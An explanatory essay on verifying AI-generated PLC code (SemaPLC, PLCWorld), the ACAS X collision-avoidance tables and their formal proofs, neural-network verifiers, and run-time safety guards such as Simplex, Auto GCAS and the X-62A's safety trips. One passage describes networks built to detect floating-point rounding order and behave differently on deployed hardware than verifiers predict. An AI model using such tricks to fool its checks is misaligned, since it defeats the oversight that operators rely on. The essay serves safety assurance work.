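In August 2026, researchers at the appliance maker Midea and the robot maker KUKA presented a system that also runs the code before accepting it. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SemaPLC*, describe an AI agent whose work must pass three checks:

- The agent compares the program with the requirement, using a checklist that engineers wrote. It asks, for instance, whether every output receives a value and what each actuator does during an alarm.
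- A compiler builds the program together with the rest of the project.
- The agent runs a test copy on PLC software, sets the inputs and compares the outputs with those it expects from the requirement.

The agent does not decide when it has finished. A separate program checks every pass the agent reports against the tools' logs, and cancels all earlier results when the agent edits the code. The agent has two attempts to repair each failed check, after which SemaPLC reports the task as incomplete. These rules prevent the agent from relying on a test that it never ran or ran only on an older version of the code. They don't help if the agent misreads the requirement, because it would then expect the wrong outputs too.

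Tu and colleagues compared SemaPLC with LLM4PLC, Agents4PLC and AutoPLC, using seven language models. In 117 tasks taken from Agents4PLC, the systems had to write a single program unit. The researchers revised 53 of these tasks because of problems such as contradictory properties or properties that are always true. In another 65 tasks, based on descriptions of ten industrial plants, the systems had to add a section to an existing project. The table gives averages over the seven models.

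| | LLM4PLC | AutoPLC | Agents4PLC | SemaPLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single units that met at least 80% of their properties | 30.2% | 62.4% | 63.9% | 72.6% |
| Plant sections that compiled within the project | 58.7% | 81.5% | 71.2% | 89.4% |
| Static score for plant sections (0–100) | 75.7 | 74.0 | 71.7 | 81.6 |
| Dynamic score for plant sections (0–100) | 22.4 | 31.4 | 30.3 | 52.2 |

The static score comes from checks on the program's text, such as whether it contains a required constant. For the dynamic score, the researchers ran each program and a hidden reference program through up to six scenarios and compared the outputs. Among the three older systems, LLM4PLC has the highest static score but the lowest dynamic score, although the three static scores are within four points of each other. An auditor who relied on the text checks would have ranked LLM4PLC above the other two.

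Part of the difference in dynamic scores comes from programs that did not compile, which score zero. But with one language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, AutoPLC's programs compiled more often than SemaPLC's (95.4% against 89.2%) and still had a lower dynamic score (45.7 against 57.4). SemaPLC also had more chances to correct its work, since it made about five times as many requests to the language model as Agents4PLC did on plant sections. With GPT-5.5, the best of the seven models, SemaPLC scored only slightly higher than Agents4PLC (65.4 against 63.6). The researchers did not repeat the runs, so this small difference could be due to chance.

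Running a program can reveal errors that compiling it does not. In one task, for a coking refinery, a controller had to use a setpoint of 500 when the flow was low and 2,500 when the transmitter failed, and the failure took priority. Agents4PLC's program compiled, but it would have used 500 when both happened together. A draft by SemaPLC used 2,500 for low flow as well as for transmitter failure. When the agent simulated low flow, it got the wrong value and corrected the program.

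Even so, SemaPLC's programs often behaved wrongly. In the researchers' breakdown for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 54.1% of the outputs they checked were correct, 24.4% had wrong values, and 18.2% were missing. The rest came from programs that did not build or run. Most of the wrong values occurred when a sensor reading went beyond its limits, as in the throttle example with the broken sensor.

For 32 programs with timers, the model checker could not prove or disprove any of the 174 properties. Test runs can exercise a timer, but only in the situations that someone chose to test.

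### Faults in the plant and between program units

The corrected tank program can still leave both valves open at once. If the operator presses stop and then drain, the program withdraws the command to the fill valve and opens the drain valve a few scans later, but a large valve may need several seconds to close. As the model checking showed, the two commands are never TRUE together. To keep the valves themselves from being open together, the program needs sensors that report when each valve has closed.

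A second program unit, perhaps one that rinses the tank, could also open the drain valve while the first unit is filling. Someone who checks each unit separately would find no fault in either.

*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-written programs on simulated plants. After every scan, the simulation moves the machines and workpieces and calculates the next sensor readings. Four practitioners reviewed the 100 tasks, and the test covers 473 combinations of task and conditions, such as how fast a device responds.

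GPT-5.5 working alone succeeded in 84% of cases on both easy and medium tasks, but in only 24.5% on hard tasks, where separate jobs share equipment. The hard tasks also involve many more signals, so shared equipment may not be the only reason for the lower success rate. Newer language models may do better.

One kind of fault involves a gripper picking up a part. The program tells the gripper to close, waits a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the gripper closes slowly, though still within its permitted range, the lift rises without the part. The commands are in the right order, so the fault appears only in a simulation of the gripper.

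Kim and colleagues also adapted SemaPLC and the three older systems to these tasks, but none of the four was consistently better than GPT-5.5 alone. SemaPLC's checks accepted its programs for 89 of the 100 tasks, but those programs broke a safety rule in 81 of 414 simulated cases. This is not a full test of the original SemaPLC, because the adapted versions worked with limited budgets and the tasks had no existing project to build on. Even the original's checks would probably miss many such faults, though, because they set the inputs directly, without a simulated plant that responds to the program's commands.

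State explosion may also have limited the older systems. Formal checks ran out of time on 63 tasks for LLM4PLC and 69 for Agents4PLC. When the researchers reran the 63 LLM4PLC checks with a limit of five minutes each instead of two, 61 ran out of time again.

One program by Agents4PLC passed its formal check but could not do its job. A gripper had to hand a part to a receiver, and a sensor reported when the receiver had the part. The AI misinterpreted the signal as meaning that the receiver was ready, so its program waited for the signal before opening the gripper. The properties it wrote for the check required the same. In the simulated plant, the gripper held the part for all 1,600 scans, because the signal could come only after the gripper let go. The program passed the check because the model checker allowed the sensor to change at any time, even before the gripper opened.

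A simulated plant can also be wrong. PLCWorld leaves out contact forces, and the researchers have not compared its machines with real ones.

### What engineers still approve

The large PLC suppliers now sell AI assistants that write code, and they expect engineers to review the result. Schneider Electric says its assistant cuts development time by up to 30–50%. It lists "oversight over automation" among its principles, and human experts review the generated logic and feed corrections back. Siemens sells the Eigen Engineering Agent, which writes code, creates test routines and fixes compile errors. Siemens' *10 ways Industrial AI is changing how engineers work* describes engineers as "reviewing output, rather than building from scratch". In another Siemens description, the user reviews the code before importing it into the project.

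None of these statements specifies how thorough the review must be, so skimming the code and working through every valve and sensor both count as review. Machinery law has its own requirements, separate from the suppliers' advice.

Companies that build control systems for plants take a similar view. Automation World's *Using AI In Large-Scale Control System Migrations* (2026) leaves validation and technical decisions to engineers when AI helps move a plant to a new control system. Brooks-Zak (2026) argues in *The Control Engineering Skills That Matter More as AI Capabilities Expand* that knowledge of the industrial process becomes more important as AI does more of the programming. But engineers may gain some of that knowledge by writing and debugging programs, and the experiments on comprehension suggest they learn less when AI does this for them.

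Available figures show the tools spreading. Siemens tried its agent with more than 100 companies in 19 countries and now offers it to over 600,000 users of its engineering software, according to Digital Engineering 24/7. In December 2026, Rockwell Automation and NVIDIA demonstrated an agent that writes PLC code without sending plant data to an outside cloud, according to EconoTimes' *Rockwell and NVIDIA Demonstrate Offline AI Agent for Local PLC Code*.

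At KUKA, the PLC work for a typical custom project used to take one person about a month, and internal reports put the average saving from AI agents at 45%. Tu and colleagues quote an engineer whose team finished all the PLC code for an urgent customer order in one day, but they do not describe how the team reviewed it. These figures do not show how much AI-written code now runs in plants, how many faults reviewers find in it, or whether it has contributed to an accident.

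For SemaPLC, final acceptance depends on tests at the plant and on commissioning, in which engineers start up the real equipment and check how it behaves. Commissioning can reveal a slow valve or a misunderstood sensor that earlier checks missed, but a mistake at this stage can damage equipment or injure someone.

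## ACAS X: collision avoidance logic computed as tables of numbers

ACAS X is a family of systems that tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. An optimiser computed its advice as tables of millions of numbers. These are much harder for engineers to read than the programs that AI writes for factories, which engineers can read but may not read carefully. Aviation authorities have nevertheless adopted a standard for ACAS Xa, the version for airliners.

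ACAS X's predecessor, TCAS, is compulsory on large airliners and follows rules that people wrote. Those rules are readable but have become hard to understand. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010) describes parameters tuned over many years and rules "whose justification has been lost". The rules also failed in situations their writers had not foreseen. Over Überlingen in 2002, TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew descended because an air traffic controller had told them to. TCAS did not reverse its advice to the second crew, and the aircraft collided. Engineers later added a rule for this situation, but Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos argue in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012) that making the logic robust in general required a new design.

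### Computing a small table

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011) proposed the new design to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*. The design starts with a model of how likely each movement of the two aircraft is. Engineers then set a penalty for each bad outcome, high for a near collision and low for disturbing the pilots. An algorithm called dynamic programming works backwards from the moment of a possible collision, calculating the expected penalty for each action in each state.

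Suppose our aircraft will pass another, called the intruder, in two steps. The intruder stays at a constant altitude, and our aircraft is 0, 1 or 2 levels above it. If our aircraft is at level 0 when they pass, they collide, which carries a penalty of 1,000. At each step the system either gives no advice or advises a climb, which carries a penalty of 10.

Without advice, our aircraft moves up one level 20% of the time, down one level 20% of the time, and otherwise stays where it is. It cannot go below level 0 or above level 2. When the system advises a climb, the pilot climbs one level 90% of the time and does not respond the other 10%.

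| Steps left | Level | Expected cost of no advice | Expected cost of "climb" | Cheaper action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 800 | 110 | Climb |
| 1 | 1 | 200 | 10 | Climb |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 10 | No advice |
| 2 | 0 | 90 | 30 | Climb |
| 2 | 1 | 28 | 11 | Climb |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | No advice |

With one step left at level 0, advising a climb has an expected penalty of 110, made up of 10 for the advisory and 100 for the 10% chance of a collision. With two steps left at level 0, the advisory again adds 10. There is a 90% chance of moving to level 1, where the best action has an expected penalty of 10, so this adds 9. The 10% chance of staying at level 0, where the expected penalty is 110, adds 11, for a total of 30.

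Now suppose that pilots always respond. With two steps left, waiting at level 0 costs 10 and climbing costs 20, while at level 1 waiting costs 8 and climbing costs 10. The system would therefore wait until the last step in both cases, which is dangerous if real pilots sometimes do not respond. A reader could object to the assumption "pilots always respond" if it were written down, but could not easily find the problem from the second table alone.

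Early versions of the real logic made a similar assumption, that pilots respond in a fixed way. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, warn that safety can suffer when pilots respond differently, so they give the optimiser probabilities for a range of responses instead.

In flight, ACAS X estimates the positions and speeds of both aircraft once a second, looks up the nearest entries in its tables and interpolates between them. In 2012 an ordinary desktop computer needed about ten minutes to compute the logic, which took up about 300 megabytes.

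### What people read instead

A later version, run 13, has one table with 698,819 points and another with 38,053,125 (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015, *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*). Reading both tables at one point per second would take about 1,350 eight-hour days and would reveal little, because the entries don't include the reasons for their values.

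People can read the model and the costs, and they can look at plots of the resulting advice. Kochenderfer and colleagues show such a plot for two aircraft in level flight, using a simplified model. It has a notch where the system delays its advice because the aircraft are at almost the same height. Many TCAS specialists found this surprising, but the delay lets the system detect which aircraft ends up higher, and may avoid advice that it would have to reverse. Each plot shows two variables and holds all the others fixed, so people can examine only a small part of the logic this way.

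Most of the evidence comes from simulation. The developers replayed more than 100,000 encounters recorded by radar. They also generated new encounters from a statistical model of US airspace, simulated particular procedures such as parallel landings, and added deliberately difficult cases. By 2012, experts had completed six rounds of reviewing the results, asking for changes and repeating the simulations. In these tests, the risk of a near-collision with ACAS X was 4.8% of the risk without any system, compared with 9.0% for TCAS. ACAS X also gave 40% fewer alerts than TCAS.

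However, ACAS X gave 38% more alerts than TCAS on approaches to parallel runways. The developers had not included such approaches in the model, so the optimiser treated aircraft flying safely side by side as a threat. Simulations revealed the problem without anyone having to find a wrong number in the table, and the developers knew which part of the model was missing.

The simulations have since grown. MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a page from the computing centre that ran some of them, mentions billions of virtual flight hours. The reliability of the results depends on how accurately the simulations model traffic and pilots. Even replaying a recorded radar track requires a model of how the pilot would have responded to different advice.

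### Approved, but not in service

RTCA, a US standards body, completed DO-385, the standard for ACAS Xa, in 2018. The FAA's matching standard for approving equipment took effect in February 2020. Maggard (2023) explains in *Collision Avoidance Systems*, an FAA presentation, that a missing or incorrect instruction to climb or descend counts as a hazardous failure. Software that could cause such a failure without warning must meet level B of DO-178C, which requires tests that make every decision in the code come out both true and false. But the code that looks up and interpolates the numbers in the tables may contain few decisions. Jeannin and colleagues call this kind of test coverage "hopelessly insufficient" for ACAS X because the important choices depend on those numbers.

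By September 2023 nobody had applied for approval under the FAA's standard. The NTSB, which investigates air accidents in the United States, reported in 2026 that no ACAS Xa system was in service. It attributed the delay partly to European rules that allowed only TCAS, since Boeing and Airbus did not want to install equipment that could not be certified for European airspace. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) removed that obstacle, but airlines are still not required to switch. The NTSB does not cite people's inability to read the tables as a reason for the delay.

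Switching from TCAS to ACAS Xa should not require new equipment in the cockpit, since the two run on the same hardware and give crews the same kinds of alert, according to Aerospace America. Related versions have flown in tests. *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr* (Rorie and Smith, 2024) reports on NASA flights with two crewed helicopters in October 2023.

Interest in ACAS Xa grew after an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wagner, 2026) reports a simulation of the same flight in which ACAS Xa would have given the crew a traffic warning eight seconds earlier than TCAS did. But ACAS Xa, like TCAS, does not tell a crew to climb or descend when their aircraft is descending and below 900 feet. When the investigators lowered this limit to 300 feet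 in simulations, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90%.

The cut-off is a simple rule outside the optimised tables that anyone can read, but people overlooked a problem with it. The NTSB explains that the rule dates from a time when aircraft waiting on the ground could set off alerts in arriving ones. Newer transponders show whether an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody had changed the rule. The NTSB has since recommended that the FAA make ACAS X compulsory, according to The Air Current.

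### Proving which advice is safe

Jeannin, Platzer and their colleagues worked with the ACAS X developers on a check that did not depend on simulation. Because they could not verify every possible flight from every point in the table, they worked out a safe region for each piece of advice. This is the set of situations in which a pilot who follows the advice cannot have a near collision, which they define as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of another aircraft.

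Suppose both aircraft fly level at the same height and the system advises a climb at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. In the model, the pilot accelerates at a quarter of gravity or more, so the aircraft reaches this speed within about three seconds. From then on, it has climbed at least 25*t* − 39 feet after *t* seconds, which reaches 100 feet after about 5.6 seconds. If the intruder needs longer than that to come within 500 feet horizontally, the advice is safe.

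That assumes the pilot reacts at once, but the model allows her five seconds. If she flies level during that time, she needs 10.6 seconds in total. In the model's worst case, she first accelerates downwards at a third of gravity and needs about 30 seconds.

The researchers combined these regions with a hybrid system, a model that mixes continuous motion with sudden changes of advice. Using the theorem prover KeYmaera, they proved that no near collision occurs if the intruder starts in the safe region for the current advice and the system only switches to advice whose safe region contains the intruder. The result holds for any number of switches because the safe region is an invariant.

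The researchers described each region with two formulas. One refers to every future moment, which makes the safety proof easier. The other consists of a few curves and lines, so a computer can check a point in the table with simple arithmetic. The researchers proved that the two are equivalent. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) estimates that the original proof took hundreds of hours of human work, and describes a method that derives the second kind of formula automatically.

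### Where the table left the safe regions

The researchers then compared the regions with the table's advice at all 648,591,384,375 combinations of points in run 13. With a pilot who reacts after three seconds, either the advice was safe or no safe advice was available at 97.7% of the combinations. At the other 2.3%, about 15.2 billion combinations, the advice fell outside its safe region although safe advice existed.

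In one of these counterexamples, the aircraft are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet a second, so they meet in about 22 seconds. The intruder is 1,200 feet higher and descending at 50 feet a second, while our aircraft is climbing at the same rate. If both continue, they swap heights and are more than 1,000 feet apart vertically when they meet. But the table's advice to our aircraft is not to climb. Our aircraft levels off after rising about 155 feet, the intruder comes down to about 89 feet above our starting height, and they miss each other by less than 70 feet.

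The researchers traced this mainly to inaccurate estimates of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began improving those estimates. In another counterexample, the table gives no advice when an intruder is 150 feet away horizontally and 1,000 feet above, descending fast. If the pilot of the lower aircraft happens to climb for one second, even the strongest instruction to descend comes too late.

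The comparison was most useful for finding specific situations for the developers to examine. The 2.3% is not a probability of collision, because the combinations include rare situations as well as common ones, and the check assumes that pilots follow each piece of advice forever, whereas ACAS X would often correct it a few seconds later. The 97.7% is also not a safety rate, because it includes the hopeless situations.

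The researchers also left out the corrections that ACAS X makes in flight for nearby ground or for coordination with another aircraft. They checked only the points in the table, although ACAS X interpolates between them and picks the action with the lowest value. Suppose "climb" has a value of 0 at one point and 10 at the next, "descend" has 10 and then 0, and "level off" has 4 at both. Halfway between the points, "level off" has the lowest value, 4, while the other two have 5. A check of the two points would miss "level off" because it has the lowest value at neither.

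### Each variable multiplies the work

The 649 billion combinations come from multiplying the numbers of values that the variables can take:

| Variable | Values |
|---|---|
| Direction and speed of horizontal motion | 187 × 37 |
| Horizontal distance | 101 |
| Vertical speed of each aircraft | 25 × 25 |
| Difference in height | 45 |
| Current advice and whether the pilot seems to be following it | 33 |

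ACAS X can store its logic in under 39 million points because the designers split the problem into two tables, but checking the advice required combining the tables again. A computer that checked a billion combinations per second would finish in 11 minutes. Adding a second intruder, with its own direction, speed, distance, vertical speed and height, would multiply the number of combinations by 786 million, and the same computer would need about 16,000 years. The designers instead handle several intruders with corrections in flight, which the comparison did not cover.

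Tables for drones have the same problem, and an aircraft's computer may not have room for them. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues looked for smaller ways to represent the tables, such as training a neural network to approximate the numbers in them. For an early version of ACAS Xu, the system for drones, 45 small networks replaced more than two gigabytes of tables with less than three megabytes.

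### Checking the networks

A neural network replaces the table with weights, which are just as unreadable, and its advice can differ from the table's. Each of the 45 networks has 300 units, and each unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs or 0, whichever is larger. Each unit is therefore in one of two states, which gives 2³⁰⁰ combinations for each network, far too many to check one by one.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) extended a standard method for solving linear inequalities so that it considers the two states of a unit separately only when necessary. They used it to check ten properties, including one that the "no advice" score never exceeds a fixed limit when the intruder is distant and much slower. The solver proved some properties and found inputs that violated others. Some checks took more than a day, and others ran out of time. The researchers also proved that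 the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

These networks have since become a standard test for verification tools. The best tools now settle almost all of the usual questions within two minutes each, largely by using graphics processors to calculate bounds on many units at once. Much larger networks remain difficult to verify, and checking ten properties reveals little about whether a network gives good advice overall.

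Two more recent papers show that the verifiers themselves can be wrong. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained networks with violations that ordinary searches miss, and some well-known verifiers wrongly declared these networks safe. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, found a problem that affects even verifiers without such bugs. Verifiers analyze networks using exact arithmetic, but a real processor rounds, and its result can depend on the order in which it adds numbers. The researchers built networks that detect this order and behave differently on the deployed machine, and such networks could fool every verifier they tested. A network is unlikely to contain such a trick by accident, but the result matters if the network's author is untrustworthy.

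### What a proof can establish about an aircraft

The philosopher James Fetzer had made a more general argument in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its premises. The premises can be true by definition for a program on an abstract machine, but a program running on a real machine is a physical process, and only observation can support claims about how it behaves. Fetzer concluded that no proof can guarantee what a real computer will do.

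Ten computer scientists protested in a letter to the journal that he had misrepresented their field, which did not claim that kind of certainty. The logician Jon Barwise replied in 1989 that the gap between a model and the world exists wherever people apply mathematics. Engineers calculate the load on a bridge from a model of steel, and the calculation is useful even though it does not prove that the steel is sound.

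The ACAS X proof has a wider gap than most, because its premises concern people as well as machines. It assumes that:

- the sensors measure positions and speeds perfectly;
- the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed;
- our aircraft does not turn;
- the pilot starts to follow the advice within five seconds and accelerates hard enough.

Some of these premises are false in some encounters. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that radar recordings show pilots do not always respond as TCAS assumes, and at Überlingen a crew did the opposite of what TCAS advised. Later proofs relax some of the premises. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) lets the intruder make its own decisions, as an opponent in a game, but its proof still needs limits on what each aircraft can do.

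Fetzer was right that no theorem can show that pilots respond within five seconds. His critics rightly replied that the theorem is still useful, and a more practical reply for ACAS X is that simulation has the same weakness. A flaw in the tables can go unnoticed if simulated pilots always react in time, just as it can if that is a premise of the proof. The proof at least has a short list of premises, which investigators can check against recorded flights. If many pilots take seven seconds, engineers can put seven into the formulas and compare the tables with the safe regions again, because the researchers proved those regions for any delay.

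## Run-time safety switches for controllers that cannot be verified

To check ACAS X, researchers compared its advice with safe regions for every combination of values in its tables. A run-time guard makes a similar comparison while a machine is operating, but only for the machine's current state. If the controller is about to put the machine in a state it could not recover from, the guard replaces the controller's commands with safer ones. Engineers then have to verify only the guard, which can be much simpler than the controller.

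### The Simplex architecture

In the Simplex architecture, an unverified controller normally runs the plant, while a monitor watches the plant's state and switches to a simple, verified fallback controller when necessary. The computer scientist Lui Sha described this design in his 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) sums up the result as a system with the safety of one algorithm and the features of another.

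In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified Bubble Sort, a simple but slow program, and want to use a faster one that is too complex to verify. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. A checker then goes through the list once to confirm that it is in order. If the result is wrong or late, Bubble Sort sorts the items instead. The output is therefore always correct, no matter who or what wrote the fast program.

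A control command is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. Sha proposes checking only whether the fallback could still keep the plant stable afterwards. If it could, the command goes through, even if it is a poor one. His example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight control software is complex, while its secondary controller is based on the 747's, which had been in use for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range that the secondary one can handle.

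According to Sha, engineers have to verify that faults in the complex controller cannot corrupt the guard, that the fallback runs on time, and that it works despite every fault they have planned for. By Barr's account, the 2005 Camry failed the first requirement because its throttle task also contained the fail-safes.

### When the guard must brake

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. A guard therefore has to act while the state is still recoverable, meaning that the fallback could keep the plant within its limits from then on.

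Suppose a car is heading for an obstacle at 20 metres per second. The fallback is to brake at 5 m/s², and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond. The car travels 20 × 0.2 = 4 metres before it starts to slow down and another 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres before it stops. The guard must therefore act at least 44 metres before the obstacle.

Even that is too late if the guard checks the car only every 0.1 seconds. At 45 metres the car can still stop with a metre to spare, so a guard that checked only the current state would do nothing. If the controller then accelerates at 3 m/s², at the next check the car is 43 metres from the obstacle, moving at 20.3 m/s, and needs 45.3 metres to stop. The guard brakes, but the car hits the obstacle at almost 5 m/s.

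To prevent this, every state the plant can reach before the next check must be recoverable, whatever the controller commands. If the car can accelerate at up to 3 m/s², the guard has to brake whenever the car is less than 47.3 metres away at a check.

This calculation uses the car's maximum acceleration but nothing about how the controller works. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a guard is therefore no harder to verify when the controller is more complex, and that engineers need not verify it again when they change the controller. The 47.3 metres would still be right even if an AI agent rewrote the controller every night.

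Few plants have such a simple formula. Engineers can calculate a recoverable region in advance, but for complicated plants the methods often find only a small part of the true region. Alternatively, the guard can simulate the fallback from the current state and check that the plant ends in a state known to be safe. The simulation may be wrong, especially over longer periods, and the guard normally checks only sample points along the simulated path.

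### Auto GCAS: a guard for pilots

The US Air Force uses a guard of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), to protect pilots from their own mistakes. Flying a working aircraft into the ground accounted for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Air Force began fitting F-16s with the system in September 2014.

Auto GCAS constantly predicts the path the aircraft would take during a recovery, which consists of a short delay, a roll to wings level and a pull-up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It compares this path with the highest terrain ahead on a digital map. When the path touches the terrain, the system takes control, carries out the recovery and hands the aircraft back to the pilot, who can end the manoeuvre at any time, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the Air Force tested the system.

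The F-16's six existing warning systems had not reduced its accident rate. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, and some warnings came so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off. *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009) therefore ranks preventing collisions third among the design priorities, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot.

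Test pilots flew towards the ground at many angles to find out how late Auto GCAS could act. They did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The developers set the system to act when between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds of reaction time remained, by which point a pilot who was in control would normally have pulled up. The last research flight included low flying among peaks and canyons to look for false alarms, or "nuisance fly-ups", according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base. Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust depended partly on the absence of these false alarms and on recoveries that resembled what a pilot would do.

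In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with 12 saves, involving 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that it can prevent 98% of such crashes, but 12 saves are too few to confirm that figure.

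Auto GCAS is simpler than a pilot, but it still needs an accurate map, a reliable position and a good model of the aircraft. For the F-22, the Air Force kept the recovery manoeuvre but replaced the terrain scan with a preset altitude. A preset altitude is easier to check, but it may leave too little room to recover from a steep, fast dive.

### AI agents in a fighter jet

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force modified to fly with experimental control software. In December 2022, AI agents controlled it on 12 test flights. Engineers could swap one agent for another in minutes, and some agents flew again within hours of an update, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. By September 2023, the team had made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights, Edwards Air Force Base reports. That is about 4,800 lines per flight, which would take a person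 24 hours to read at 200 lines an hour.

The team did not change the aircraft's "safety trips", which date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a safety trip disengages the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that this can be "disconcerting" because at first things still seem to be going wrong. But he said that with the trips, each test was no riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight. An official on one of the AI projects said the trips made the rapid updates possible.

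The team also gave the agents structural limits before the real flights, because the simulations in which they learned to fight had not penalised them for overloading the airframe, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. DARPA (2023), the US military research agency behind one of the projects, reported that the first flights brought no major problems but some differences from the simulations.

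Two pilots were on board during the flights before the first dogfights. They switched between agents to compare them and, according to the programme's manager, never had to take control from the AI. In September 2023 the X-62A fought F-16s flown by people, first defensively and then nose to nose, coming within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles an hour.

This record is encouraging but short. Even 21 flights in a row without a takeover would be consistent with a long-run takeover rate of 13%. The safety trips and the pilots were better reasons to allow the tests than the agents' behaviour. A drone has no safety pilot, so it would need an automatic fallback that can keep it flying or land it.

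Newer guards for the X-62A intervene more gradually. The guard described in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) mixes the pilot's command with the fallback's, giving the fallback more weight as the aircraft nears a limit. If the pilot commands 8 g and the fallback 1 g, a weight of one quarter for the fallback gives 6.25 g. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the system kept the aircraft within limits on altitude, g-force and location, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. In these tests it supervised a person, not an AI. In August 2026, the Air Force announced that it had also tested rules that keep AI agents within limits set by the user (Bennet, 2026, *Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test Programs*).

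### A standard for guards

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021), from the international standards body ASTM, turns the Simplex idea into requirements, mainly for drones. It covers any function, including AI, that developers have not assured by the usual aviation methods. One of its examples is Auto GCAS, with the pilot as the "unassured function".

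The standard adds an input manager to Sha's monitor, switch and fallback. The input manager checks that the data reaching the guard are in range and consistent with one another. Designers must also account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery. In the braking example, these delays include the 0.2 seconds and the time between checks. Designers should also keep false alarms at an acceptable rate and prevent the system from switching rapidly back and forth.

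A guard covers only the conditions in which its monitor can detect trouble and its fallback can deal with it. Designers have to work out what those conditions are, and the aircraft may use the unassured function only in them. The same rule would limit the car's speed in fog. If the sensors can detect an obstacle no more than 30 metres away, the brakes can stop the car in time only below about 16 m/s, even with continuous checks. At 20 m/s the car is outside the guard's coverage, even though the guard is working correctly.

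Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the ASTM F3269 standard, explain that the guard needs the same level of assurance as the function it limits would have needed. If a controller would have had to meet level A, its guard must meet level A. Assuring the guard takes less work because it is smaller and changes less often. Under the 2021 version of the standard, developers can also upgrade the unassured function after certification with minimal change to the approval, but they should not use a guard to make up for a badly designed controller.

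### Where guards fall short

Braking works as a fallback because a stationary car is usually safe. An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, but it may be able to circle in a clear area. Some industrial plants have no safe state within reach. Shutting off a cooling pump, for instance, can cause the overheating that the guard is meant to prevent.

A fallback can also fail because the plant has changed. If a wet road halves a car's braking to 2.5 m/s², the car needs 84 metres to stop from 20 m/s. A guard that brakes 44 metres from an obstacle would let the car hit it at 14 m/s. Engineers could set the guard for wet roads, but then it would brake unnecessarily early on dry ones.

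Such caution reduces performance, since the controller can operate only in states from which the fallback can recover. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) enlarge this set of states in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* by giving the guard several fallback controllers to choose from. Their system kept a mobile robot safe both when they injected faults and when a controller trained by imitation was driving.

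Wrong sensor data can cause the guard and the controller to fail together. A range check would reject a throttle command of 4,000, but it would accept a false reading of 60 because it is plausible. A second sensor helps only if it fails independently of the first. In the Toyota pedal, a tin whisker had connected the two sensors. With AI, the fault may be in the software that interprets the sensor data. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore applies the Simplex architecture to perception, since a guard on the brakes cannot react to an obstacle that the system has not detected.

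Guards can also interfere with one another. Auto GCAS could pull an F-16 up into the path of another aircraft, and a system that avoids other aircraft could push it down into the ground. The Air Force's engineers had to make each system account for the other's hazard. F3269 requires an arbitrator to choose when monitors disagree, but Nagarajan and colleagues say more research is needed on how it should choose. Verifying each guard separately would not reveal the conflict, as with the two program units that shared a drain valve.

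Some harm becomes visible only when it is too late to prevent. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most guards check for immediate dangers such as collisions. A vehicle can follow a collision-free route and still use too much of its budget to complete its mission. A controller might also wear out an engine without crossing any limit that a sensor can measure.

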